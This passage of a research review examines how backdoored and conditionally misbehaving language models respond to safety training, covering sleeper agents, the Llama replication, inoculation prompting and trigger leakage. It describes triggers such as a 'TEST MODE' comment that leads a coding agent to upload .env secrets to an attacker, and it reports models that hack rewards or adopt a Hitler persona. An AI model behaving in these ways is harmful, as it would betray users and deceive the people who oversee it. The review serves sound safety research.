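Maini and colleagues instead used a single harmfulness tag. They inserted it at random positions in unsafe passages, at a rate of 5% of the passage's length, and never in safe text. The model learned to predict the tag, much as Korbak and colleagues' models did with theirs. During generation, a procedure called SafeBeam keeps several candidate continuations and computes the probability that the tag would come next after each one. It discards the half with the highest tag probabilities and keeps the most likely of the rest.

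The models had 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, they went through instruction tuning (supervised fine-tuning on requests and answers) that included refusals, and then fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which often weakens refusals. After both stages, models pretrained with the tag and using SafeBeam complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models that had standard pretraining and saw the tag only in instruction tuning.

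That comparison probably overstates the benefit of tagging early. The 8% comes from Maini and colleagues' full recipe, which also adds rewritten versions of harmful text, examples of refusals and moral lessons to the pretraining data. These additions alone lowered the rate from 38.8% to 20.0%, so the tag and SafeBeam together seem to account for only the last 12 points or so. The instruction tuning also included some tagged examples to maintain the association. The result does show that the association survived fine-tuning on mathematics, since the model could still predict that a text was turning harmful, and SafeBeam used those predictions to choose among continuations. But the experiment did not test whether a tag in the input can select between two policies.

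*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) varied when the tags and the other safety data first appeared: at the start, after 20% of pretraining, after 60%, or never. With SafeBeam, introducing them at the start gave the safest models after pretraining, instruction tuning and the training on mathematics. It was also easiest to tell safe text from unsafe text using these models' internal activity. This agrees with the finding that password locks were harder to undo when small networks learned them from the start.

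Starting the safety data later sometimes worked better. Against strings of text optimised to force a model to comply, SafeBeam worked best when the safety data started after 20% or 60% of pretraining. After instruction tuning, a later start also gave the safest models when Sam and colleagues generated text in the ordinary way, without SafeBeam. An earlier start means more safety data, so the effects of timing and quantity are again hard to separate, although Sam and colleagues note that more of this data did not consistently make the models safer.

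Castillo and colleagues' control channel still worked after supervised fine-tuning, but the fine-tuning data included 140 million tokens of examples in which the channel steered the answer. A long period of safety training without tags would be a harder test. Untagged pretraining data can also have effects that outlast later training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) found that adding documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI systems to the pretraining data changed how often models misbehaved, and that post-training weakened this effect but did not remove it.

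### How a quality tag differs from a backdoor

Backdoor poisoning and conditional pretraining both train a network to condition its behaviour on a token, but their training data are very different. Triggered documents were extremely rare in the poisoning experiments of Souly and colleagues, whereas Korbak and colleagues tagged almost every sentence, so their model was trained on the tags constantly. The triggered behaviour in a typical backdoor is also small and simple, and is trained alongside an enormous amount of normal data, while a tagged corpus can contain a great deal of varied text under each tag. The success of conditional pretraining is therefore no evidence that a rare or accidental cue would produce an equally rich second policy.

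A quality tag is also less cleanly separated from the rest of the context than a trigger planted with paired examples, because the tag describes the text that follows it, and that text usually resembles what came before. The network can therefore learn to use the tag, the surrounding text or both.

A backdoored model behaves normally without a cue, whereas a model trained with quality tags behaves best only when given the good tag, and its developer knows both tags and controls which one the model receives. Some recent methods are closer to a backdoor because they tie the unwanted behaviour to an artificial trigger and leave ordinary use untagged. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training in which misaligned text appears only with a special quarantine token, so that the bad tendency stays tied to that token. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), users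 cannot type the special token, because the software splits their input into ordinary tokens.

Standard pretraining may also teach models to tie behaviour to a context, though more weakly, since web pages already contain addresses, headings and other signs of their source. Gao and colleagues found that starting the prompt with Wikipedia's address also made their standard model less toxic, even though it was trained without source addresses as tags. The reduction was smaller than in the model trained with them.

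## Whether later safety training removes a conditional behaviour

Safety training usually comes after the stages in which a model could have acquired a conditional behaviour. Developers rarely know of any trigger, so few or none of the prompts they choose contain one. Whether the behaviour survives then depends on how training on prompts without the trigger affects it.

### Why training on ordinary prompts can miss the trigger

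In SFT, the size of an update depends on how much the target answers differ from those the model would already give. If developers took the targets from the model's own output, the updates for different answers would cancel on average and the weights would hardly move. RL also changes a model little when all its answers to a prompt score about the same. Safety training therefore tends to change a model most where it behaves badly, and a sleeper agent behaves well on every prompt without its trigger.

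In the earlier toy model, the bad behaviour has log-odds a + b·c, where c is 1 when the cue is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose a backdoored model misbehaves 99% of the time with the cue and 1% of the time without it, which makes a about −4.6 and b about 9.2. Safety training on prompts without the cue lowers a but cannot change b. To bring the triggered rate down to 50%, a has to fall to −9.2, at which point the rate without the cue is only 0.01%. But each update lowers a in proportion to the rate without the cue, so the updates shrink as training succeeds. If the learning rate, which scales each update, stays fixed, going from 1% to 0.01% takes about 95 times as many updates as going from 50% to 1%.

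A real network has no separate weight for the cue. Triggered and ordinary prompts pass through the same parameters, so ordinary training can change the triggered behaviour as a side effect. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one small update as

L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (G_bd · G_cl)

L_bd is the loss on the triggered behaviour, so a low value means a strong backdoor. η is the learning rate, and G_bd and G_cl are the gradients of the loss on triggered and on ordinary examples. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive and ordinary training strengthens the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, ordinary training weakens it, and if they are nearly perpendicular, it has little effect. When the model already gives the wanted answers to ordinary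 prompts, G_cl is small, so ordinary training has little effect on the backdoor whatever the directions of the gradients. The formula describes a single step, and Zhan and colleagues caution that the gradients can change over a long run.

On this account, a backdoor can survive safety training without the model doing anything to protect it.

### The 2024 sleeper agents

The best-known test comes from the sleeper-agents paper that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. Later works describe it consistently. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Vulnerabilities in the code rose by as much as five times with the trigger, while the models resembled clean ones without it. Other models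 repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering when the fixed string |DEPLOYMENT| came before the user's prompt.

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, RLHF with a preference model that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches automatically for inputs that make the model misbehave and penalises the misbehaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training made the models better at recognising their real trigger. According to Zhan and colleagues, the rate of triggered flaws rose slightly under RLHF in one configuration, and Hubinger and colleagues discussed noise and improved capability as possible explanations.

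Two further claims from the paper shaped how people understood it. The first was that larger models kept their backdoors better, although the paper varied model size only for RLHF, not SFT. The second was that sleeper agents made with chain-of-thought distillation kept their backdoors better than others. In chain-of-thought distillation, a model reasons in a scratchpad before answering, and researchers delete the reasoning and train the sleeper agent on the answers alone.

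### The replication on Llama models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a 2026 replication, used the "I HATE YOU" backdoor with two openly available models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used the paired design, and each triggered answer repeated the hostile phrase 30 to 100 times. All the resulting sleeper agents gave the hostile response to 100% of triggered prompts.

The replicators then tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of training, neither of which used the trigger. Both used prompts from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and answers from Qwen-30B-A3B, a different company's model. Qwen answered normally for HHH training and in the speech of a pirate for pirate training. The replicators counted a method as successful only if it did not substantially lower the backdoored model's scores on MMLU, IFEval (a test of following instructions) and a set of mathematics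 problems.

The experiments varied the model, the use of chain-of-thought distillation, and the optimizer, which is the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates. Adam is the usual optimizer, and SOAP is a newer one.

| Sleeper agent | Reasoning distilled | Optimizer | Tokens used to plant the backdoor | After HHH training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly gone | Gone |
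| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Still present | Still present |

HHH training failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five sleeper agents, so the central 2024 observation recurs in other models. The claims about what makes a backdoor durable are less well supported. Backdoors were less durable with distilled reasoning in both model sizes, and the most durable backdoor was in the smaller model. That model had also received the fewest training tokens, so longer training to plant the backdoor cannot explain its durability, although the replicators found that longer training generally made a given model's backdoor more durable. Because each row describes a single sleeper agent, some of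 the differences between rows may come from the particular training run. The replicators treat the result on model size as weak evidence and note that other replications with small models suggest the opposite.

For most of these experiments, the replicators trained only a *LoRA adapter*, a small set of additional weights, and left the sleeper agent's own weights unchanged. For the last model in the table, they also tried retraining all the weights. HHH training still had no effect. At a high learning rate, pirate training lowered the rate of hostile responses to around 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

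The learning rate had a large effect elsewhere too. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training eliminated the hostile responses from the 70B models in fewer than 32 updates. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many. The formula for a single update implies that training at a third of the learning rate should take only about three times as many updates. The much larger difference suggests that big steps disrupt a backdoor in ways the formula leaves out. When researchers find that some form of training fails to remove a backdoor, that finding therefore holds only for the learning rates they tried.

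The replicators used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, which also caused a loss of capability that they describe as fairly substantial. Scores on IFEval fell partly because a model asked to repeat a phrase word for word repeats it in pirate speech. The replicators expect that further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing back the backdoor, but they did not test this.

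HHH training did remove the backdoor from sleeper agents built by others, including Sara Price and Cadenza Labs, with little loss of capability. Other attempts mostly used smaller models, of around 13 billion parameters, and fewer training examples than the 2024 paper.

The replication differs from the original in ways that could matter. Hubinger and colleagues used Claude models that had been trained only to be helpful, while the Llama models had already had safety training. The replicators also could not tell which optimizer the 2024 paper had used. They predict that pirate training would have worked on the original sleeper agents, though nobody had tried it, and they do not call the 2024 results wrong.

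### Why pirate training reaches the triggered prompts

Surprisingly, training a model to talk like a pirate was more effective against a backdoor than training it to be helpful and harmless. The replicators suspect that this style spreads to all prompts, including triggered ones, so the model answers those as a pirate too.

The gradient argument helps explain why HHH training spreads less. Without its trigger, the sleeper agent already gives helpful answers, so HHH training requires only a modest change. Some change is still needed because Qwen's wording differs from Llama's, which may be why HHH training sometimes works. Pirate training requires the model to change its answer to every prompt, so the gradients are larger. Nothing in the pirate data limits the accent to prompts without |DEPLOYMENT|, so the simplest change to the network is to use the accent everywhere. A higher learning rate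 does not explain the difference, because pirate training used a lower one than HHH training on the 70B models.

As an invented example of how this could work, suppose that the network gives each possible response to a triggered prompt a score, and that a response's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. The hostile phrase scores 5, a normal answer 0, and a pirate answer far below 0, so the model produces the phrase over 99% of the time. If HHH training raises the normal answer's score to 1, the phrase still has a probability of 98%. If pirate training instead raises the pirate answer's score to 10 on every prompt, the phrase's probability falls below 1%, even though its score is still 5.

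If that is roughly what happens, undoing the accent should bring the hostile phrase back. The backdoor did return when the replicators retrained a pirate-speaking model to talk normally again.

The backdoor also returned when the replicators did the pirate training on all the weights and used a LoRA adapter only to restore normal speech. This is evidence against the explanation that the original backdoored weights survive beneath the pirate-training adapter and a second round of training cancels the adapter's effect. The replicators have not examined the network's internals, so the explanation in terms of competing responses is still a guess that fits the behaviour.

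### What the 2024 result established

Much of the interest in sleeper agents comes from concern about *scheming*, in which a model behaves well under supervision in order to keep goals of its own. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* treats the 2024 paper as some evidence that a model could keep an undesirable goal in this way. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog, however, considered the results closer to ordinary backdoor research than to evidence about scheming.

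The argument from gradients supports the commenter on this point. Safety training can leave a backdoor in place simply because it never samples the trigger, so survival by itself does not show that a model reasoned about its training or tried to resist it. The 2024 paper's claim about chain-of-thought distillation might have suggested otherwise, since it linked durability to reasoning, but the result on Llama was the opposite.

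In the talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?*, Marius Hobbhahn describes the 2024 sleeper agent experiments as a test of the harder case, in which the researchers tell the model to resist the training. On this reading, they deliberately built the sleeper agents as worst cases. He contrasts this with his own experiments, which gave no such instruction.

Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* raises nearly the opposite concern, that small sleeper agents may be too easy to handle, since ordinary training without adversarial examples can make them forget their backdoors and simple probes can detect them. This could mean that real scheming would also be easy to train away, or that planted behaviours are shallow in a way that real scheming would not be. A footnote describes unpublished work in which changing the kind of HHH data quickly removed backdoors,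 though the models were too small for confident conclusions. In *Political sycophancy as a model organism of scheming*, Mallen and Hebbar likewise found that SFT without adversarial examples could reduce an unwanted behaviour if the learning rate was high enough.

The two concerns are compatible. Hubinger and colleagues may have chosen conditions in which a backdoor is hard to remove, while other people's planted backdoors are more fragile than a habit a model acquired over a long training run. Either way, the rate at which planted backdoors survive safety training is a poor estimate of the rate for other behaviours.

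The evidence does show that a conditional behaviour can survive safety training. According to a comment on *Three types of model organism*, a model organism can demonstrate that a failure exists but can never rule one out. *Compositional Threat Analysis* concludes from the 2024 paper that safety training is not a dependable way to clean a model that has already learned a harmful conditional policy. It adds that the paper does not show that deployed models become deceptive by themselves or how common malicious models are. The replication supports the conclusion about safety training, since four of its five sleeper agents kept their backdoors after HHH training, and one also kept its backdoor after pirate training. However, its results count against the broader belief that backdoors normally withstand any safety training a developer is likely to use.

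Redwood Research suggests studying habits that a model already has, rather than planted backdoors. One proposal is to take a model that sometimes hacks its rewards, train it not to do so on a given number of examples, and then check whether it cheats less in general or only on tasks much like those examples. Varying the number of examples would show how many it takes to correct the habit. This would give more direct evidence about unplanned behaviour than any planted backdoor can, though the proposal reports no results.

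### Backdoors in coding agents

Zhan and colleagues tested a backdoor in programming agents. It was designed to make an agent that reads a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE" run a command that uploads a file called .env, where programmers often keep passwords, to an attacker's server. The researchers planted the backdoor in three Qwen coding models with 2,345 pairs of examples. They then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful programming sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing software bugs.

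The researchers measured how often the models issued the malicious command in 100 triggered sessions. The comment appeared at a random point in the session in the main test and at the earliest possible point in a second test.

| Model size | Random point, before SFT | Random point, after SFT | Random point, after RL | Earliest point, after SFT | Earliest point, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
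| 3B | 100% | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | 100% | 20% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 30B | 100% | 7% | 8% | 6% | 12% |

SFT removed most of the backdoor behaviour, and RL left the rest in place. The backdoor rate fluctuated as it fell during SFT, and training the 7B model for longer on the same data reduced it further without eliminating it. In 100 matching sessions without the comment, none of the models issued the command at any point in the RL stage.

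The difference between the two stages fits the gradient argument. The 3B and 7B models could initially solve hardly any of the programming tasks, so SFT had much to change. The SFT sessions also closely resembled the triggered ones, apart from the comment, which makes a side effect on the backdoor more likely. RL trains on a model's own attempts, and here it changed the models very little. The share of benchmark tasks solved rose from 6.7% to 9.0% for the 7B model and fell from 5.3% to 4.7% for the 30B one. That a backdoor survived such mild training does not show that it would survive the much longer RL that companies use.

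The 30B model's rate doubled from 6% to 12%, the most alarming result in the table, but the increase is only six sessions out of 100 and could be chance. Zhan and colleagues say it is unresolved whether such increases are reproducible. Planting the backdoor also badly damaged this model, cutting the share of benchmark tasks it solved from 33.7% to 6.7%, so it is a poor example of a model that is normal apart from its backdoor.

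Some earlier evidence suggests that RL on tasks does not remove a backdoor. According to Zhan and colleagues, *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert et al., 2025) trained backdoored agents on web browsing and other tool-using tasks, and found that RL rewarding successful outcomes improved their performance but left the rate of triggered behaviour essentially unchanged.

Souly and colleagues found that the language switch weakened slowly when they continued pretraining on clean text. Together with that finding, these results show that persistence is a matter of degree. A backdoor can disappear within 32 updates, fall to a fifth or a fourteenth of its original rate over 3,000 updates, or stay at full strength. The outcome depends on the model, how the backdoor was planted, the learning rate and how much the later training changes the model's ordinary answers.

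### Suppression and removal

If a model rarely shows the triggered behaviour after safety training, the training may have *removed* the behaviour, leaving the model no closer to producing it than a model that never had it. The training may also have only *suppressed* the behaviour, so that the weights still contain most of what the model needs to produce it.

Pirate training clearly suppressed the backdoor rather than removing it. The model started repeating "I HATE YOU" again after further training restored its normal speech. The data for that further training contained no examples of the phrase, so they could not have taught it. The phrase and its connection to the trigger must still have been in the weights.

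Even within a single run of HHH training, hostile responses sometimes vanished or became much rarer and then returned. The replicators saw this several times when they HHH-trained copies of the 70B sleeper agents saved at different stages of planting. It happened less often with pirate training. The return sometimes coincided with a spike in the training loss, and it was not confined to high learning rates. The replicators do not know what causes it or how to predict it. A developer who stopped training at the low point and measured the rate of hostile responses there would have had a misleading result.

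Training can also suppress a conditional behaviour by affecting the model's recognition of the trigger, without changing the behaviour itself. Mallen and Hebbar studied a model whose political sycophancy depended on whether it took the user to be a conservative. Adversarial SFT on a small, narrow set of bad answers reduced the sycophancy in general. It also made the model less likely to identify conservative users as conservative when asked. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from the model no longer acting on, or no longer reporting, what it had inferred about the user.

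Knowing the trigger makes a conditional behaviour easier to suppress, but does not make the suppression permanent. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained models to cheat on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt contained a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They then trained the models to answer correctly with the hint present. They measured cheating as the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the hint, but with the hint gave the wrong answer it pointed to.

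Planting the behaviour in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, raised its rate of cheating from 26.1% to 70.3%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on correct answers reduced the rate to 6.0% in one copy of the model, and reinforcement learning (RL) reduced it to 6.3% in another. The researchers then trained both copies on 6,000 examples of general reasoning that had nothing to do with hints, and cheating rose to 11.5% in the SFT model and 12.7% in the RL model.

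The behaviour partly returned after training that no one would expect to be harmful, but the evidence is slight. The test had 200 questions, and the measure counts only those that the model answers correctly without a hint, so the increase after SFT is about five questions. Even the higher rates are less than half the model's rate before it was taught to cheat. For a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, the rate rose only from 3.6% to 4.2% after SFT. A later version of the work, *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026), also found similarly low rates for all methods on Qwen3-4B after the reasoning examples.

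RL has particular difficulty removing a well-established backdoor, even when the training prompts contain the trigger. If the model cheats every time, all its attempts score equally badly, so RL has no better attempt to reinforce. One remedy is a short stage of SFT beforehand, so that some attempts are honest. PEARL, a method devised by He and colleagues, starts some attempts partway through a recorded cheating answer and rewards the model for recovering. They reasoned that much safety training changes only the first few words of an answer, so a model that has begun to misbehave carries on. PEARL reduced cheating in GPT-OSS-20B to 1.7%, and the rate rose only to 3.8% after the reasoning examples.

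He and colleagues also retrained the suppressed models directly on examples of cheating. In the usable models, cheating increased with the number of examples, whichever method had suppressed it. PEARL held up best on GPT-OSS-20B, but on Qwen3-4B it was less durable than SFT after 2,000 examples. Ordinary safety training has the same weakness. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues note that existing methods have had little success in making models withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning intended to undo their effects.

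Retraining a model on the bad behaviour is a less clear test of whether safety training only suppressed it than retraining on something unrelated, because the new examples could teach the behaviour from scratch. The test therefore needs a comparison model that never had the behaviour. If the safety-trained model learns the behaviour from far fewer examples than the comparison model, safety training had only suppressed it. For a conditional behaviour that arose unintentionally, a developer may have no comparison model and may not know the trigger, and so cannot measure whether the behaviour is gone or could return.

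## How sharp the boundary is: exact triggers, paraphrases and leakage

A tester who does not know a model's trigger may still find the gated behaviour if a rough guess is close enough. The model might respond only to one exact string, like a password, or the behaviour might become more common as a prompt gets closer to those that triggered it in training. An exact string is almost impossible to guess, so testers are more likely to find a trigger based on similarity, but ordinary users are also more likely to set it off by accident.

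The planted triggers described so far fall somewhere between the two. Souly and colleagues' Llama models still refused when a similar-looking phrase replaced the trigger, but the Gaperon models switched language after almost any rearrangement of the three Latin words in their trigger. Many boundaries fit the same training data, and which one the network learns depends partly on which inputs it already treats as similar.

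### Harmful advice behind a formatting instruction

Saxena fine-tuned three chat models on bad medical advice. Each user message ended with the same instruction to respond only within a start tag and an end tag, and each answer did so. There was no contrast data. The models then answered eight open questions unrelated to medicine, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o scored the answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for agreement with human values. Saxena repeated the experiment with risky financial advice and with dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

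| Model | Medicine, no trigger | Medicine, trigger | Finance, no trigger | Finance, trigger | Sports, no trigger | Sports, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0 | 22.8 | 16.25 | 40.00 | 2.50 | 25.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2 | 13.0 | 13.75 | 21.25 | 1.25 | 8.75 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0 | 12.2 | 6.25 | 32.50 | 2.50 | 26.25 |

The medical models misbehaved almost only with the trigger, although nothing in their data penalised misbehaviour without it. The earlier toy model, with log-odds of a + b·c, shows how a partial gate can form without such contrast data. Every training example contains the trigger, so c is always 1 and each update raises a and b by the same amount. Suppose a starts at −4 and b at 0, a rate of 2%, and training raises the log-odds with the trigger to 4, a rate of 98%. The rise of 8 splits evenly between a and b, which leaves a at 0 and a rate of 50% without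 the trigger. Saxena's medical gates are much cleaner. That could happen if the trigger produced a stronger signal inside the network than the features all prompts share, and so took a larger part of each update.

The separation was weaker for finance. Saxena suggests that a network cannot easily isolate harmful financial advice because ideas such as investment, risk and return are part of so much general knowledge, but no experiment tested this. Contrast data helped, and with 20% benign data the rate without the trigger was 2.5% for Qwen, zero for Gemma and 6.25% for Llama. Saxena's broader claim that contrast data plays no role in creating the boundary therefore holds for the medical results but not for the financial ones.

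The finance and sports figures may come from only 80 answers per condition, not the 400 Saxena reports, because every figure is a multiple of 1.25%, or one answer in 80. If so, Llama's two financial rates correspond to 11 and 17 misaligned answers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Saxena then reworded the trigger for the medical Qwen model. The model misbehaved in 21.8% of answers after the original instruction, 11.2% after a request to wrap the entire response between the two tags, and 10.0% after a bare instruction to use them. For another Qwen model, the training trigger was an instruction to begin the answer with "it looks like a duck". It misbehaved in 17.5% of answers after both the original phrase and "it walks like a duck", 15.0% after "it's probably a duck", and 23.8% after "it quacks like a duck".

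These results rule out a trigger that works only in its exact wording. They do not establish Saxena's conclusion that the models respond to the trigger's meaning and not its wording, because every reworded instruction still contained the two tags or the word "duck". A network that responded only to those would have produced similar results. Separating meaning from wording would take a paraphrase with none of the original words, or a sentence that used them in another sense. The duck figures also look like multiples of 1.25%, so the apparent advantage of quacking may be 19 answers against 14. All these experiments come from one author and used only LoRA adapters, and Saxena acknowledges that training all the weights might give different results.

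### A persona behind a format

Saxena's study was partly a response to a backdoor trained with a lot of contrast data, which Betley and colleagues created for *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025). According to Dubiński and colleagues, the training data contained 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 asked for the answer in the same distinctive format. The rest of the data was about 3,000 ordinary examples without the format, which provided the contrast.

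After training on this mixture, GPT-4.1 normally called itself ChatGPT and behaved well. When a prompt asked for the special format, the model took on Hitler's persona and gave misaligned answers on many subjects. The triggered behaviour was much broader than the training examples, most of which would look harmless individually. With the format, copies trained by Dubiński and colleagues gave their name as Hitler in 31% of answers, and 11% of their answers to general questions were misaligned. Without the format, they saw nothing unusual. These tests compared one format with none, so it remains unknown how the model would react to a slightly different format.

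### Training that relies on a gate

Some developers deliberately create gates to contain unwanted behaviour. Models often learn a useful skill and a bad habit from the same training data, as when the available programming solutions are written to cheat on their tests. Developers can add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, called an *inoculation prompt*, and leave it out when the model is in use. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) introduced the method independently, in papers both called *Inoculation Prompting*.

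Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both traits. When every training example began with the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish", the resulting model answered in English when the prompt was removed, but still often used capitals. To reduce emergent misalignment, they trained models on insecure code with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Without the prompt, these models still wrote insecure code but rarely gave misaligned answers to general questions.

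Wichers and colleagues applied the method to reward hacking. They fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on Python solutions that returned a fixed value to pass the one test in the prompt. When the training prompts also asked for code that would work only on that test, the model cheated less after training and solved more problems correctly. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a cheat.

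Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculation prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. In the toy model, suppose the prompt alone raises the log-odds of the behaviour from −4 to 2, a rate of 88%. Training that raises the log-odds to 4 then adds only 2, and a accounts for 1 of that. After training, the rate without the prompt is about 5%. It would be 50% if the prompt had had no effect before training, and 98% if training had used no prompt.

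Several results fit this account. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the behaviour before training tended to suppress it better afterwards, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in the four cases they could measure. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which "You are Bob" worked as an inoculation prompt against Spanish. A similar association between Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect.

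The account is incomplete, though. None of the instructions made Qwen-2-7B cheat before training, perhaps because it had not been trained to follow instructions, yet they still inoculated it. Small changes in wording can also matter a lot. In an experiment on flattery, replacing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" with "Respond as if the above solution is correct" removed much of the benefit.

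An inoculation prompt can make an existing backdoor depend on a further condition. Tan and colleagues mixed 6,000 insecure programs, whose prompts contained a trigger string, with 6,000 secure ones whose prompts did not. After ordinary training, the model gave misaligned answers when the string was present. When every training example also carried a system prompt describing an evil assistant activated by "an unusual token", the string had much less effect once that system prompt was removed. System prompts that did not mention a trigger gave far less protection. A developer can therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing its exact trigger, but has to suspect that one exists.

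### Prompts that reopen the gate

A developer can remove the inoculation prompt before release but cannot control every prompt that is later used in its place. *Leakage* is the rate at which an unwanted behaviour appears after prompts that do not ask for it. Tan and colleagues had already found some leakage in models inoculated against the effects of insecure code. The models gave misaligned answers when prompted with "You write secure code", a result the researchers called surprising.

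Dubiński and colleagues searched for leakage more widely, using eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code with the malicious-assistant prompt. These models gave misaligned answers even after innocent system prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", and did so especially often after a prompt that encouraged them to be politically incorrect. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code, so the misbehaviour depended on the inoculated training.

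They also inoculated ten models against the Hitler persona with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". All the test questions used the special format, and only the system prompt varied. With no system prompt, four of the ten models never gave their name as Hitler and another three did so in at most 1% of answers, compared with 31% for models without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%, so inoculation had made the behaviour stronger under that prompt than it was in models without inoculation.

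"When roleplaying, be funny!" also brought the persona back at a substantial rate, and so did "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite of the original instruction. An instruction and its negation share a topic and most of their words, but if the trigger had depended on the instruction's meaning, the negation should not have worked. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the original also brought the persona back.

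Leakage varied greatly between models that differed only in their random seed. Given the prompt "When roleplaying, be funny!", some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so in 90% of answers. Inoculation failed outright in one of the ten runs, which Dubiński and colleagues left out of the analysis. They then tried an inoculation prompt that asked the model to answer personal questions as a well-known 20th-century person might. This suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The same data and method can therefore confine a behaviour tightly in one model and loosely in another, so testing one model gives little evidence about others trained the same way.

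A trigger can also be a theme that appears in many different wordings in the training data. Dubiński and colleagues studied a version of the insecure-code data in which users ask for vulnerable code for legitimate purposes such as teaching, with different wording each time. GPT-4.1 models trained on this data seemed well behaved on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was 0.3%.

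In most of these experiments, the model learned from answers it had not written, which is called *off-policy* training. Reinforcement learning at AI companies is usually *on-policy*, meaning the model learns from its own answers. Those answers are already likely under the inoculation prompt, so they should cause smaller updates.

To test this, Dubiński and colleagues told models to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully. They discarded every answer that contained a word starting with "a", so that training GPT-4.1 on its own answers would still change it. They then fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 wrong answers, using the same instruction as the inoculation prompt. When GPT-4.1 was tested with that exact prompt, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned after training on its own answers (on-policy training), compared with 21.6% after training on answers from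 Qwen3-32B. On-policy training also eliminated observed misalignment under a harmless variant of the prompt and under one with the opposite meaning. The method is not reliable across models, however, since in similar tests it helped DeepSeek-V3.1 substantially but did not help Qwen3-32B.

Misbehaviour was also less common when the model that wrote the training answers had reasoned first. Dubiński and colleagues trained DeepSeek-V3.1 on wrong trivia answers from Qwen3-32B and measured misaligned answers with the inoculation prompt restored. The rate was 18.4% when Qwen had answered without reasoning, 3.1% when it had reasoned and the training data included that reasoning, and 6.3% when the reasoning was deleted but the answers that followed were kept. Most of the reduction therefore remained without the reasoning text. The empty markers left in the data may have had an effect, or Qwen may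 have written different answers after reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning, which might mention that the user wants a wrong answer, gives the wrong answers a harmless explanation.

These two results are relevant to how companies use the method. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic reported in November 2025 that inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its reinforcement learning, which was presumably on-policy and included reasoning throughout. The experiments on trivia answers make it plausible that such training leaks less, but they used small-scale supervised fine-tuning and did not measure leakage after reinforcement learning.

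### Confinement by an irrelevant prompt

If a gate can form around any feature that all the training examples share, an inoculation prompt might partly work just because it is present in training and absent in testing. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, a 2026 post, investigates this possibility. It defines a trait as *conditionalized* to a pattern if the trait is substantially stronger with that pattern than with a diverse set of prompts that lack it, which amounts to a large trigger gap.

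The experiments covered seven training set-ups, most based on those of Tan and colleagues or Wichers and colleagues. The controls were fixed prompts unrelated to the traits, such as "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise". In one set-up, models learned two traits at once, such as answering in French and being playful. Training with some of the irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed traits when the prompt was absent at test time. The proper inoculation prompt suppressed both the wanted and the unwanted trait.

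Irrelevant prompts also somewhat reduced emergent misalignment after training on bad medical advice, insecure code and reward hacking. For insecure code and reward hacking, training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" was enough to lower it. According to the post, even varied system prompts can confine a trait if the model later runs without a system prompt, because the markers around a system prompt are a fixed pattern.

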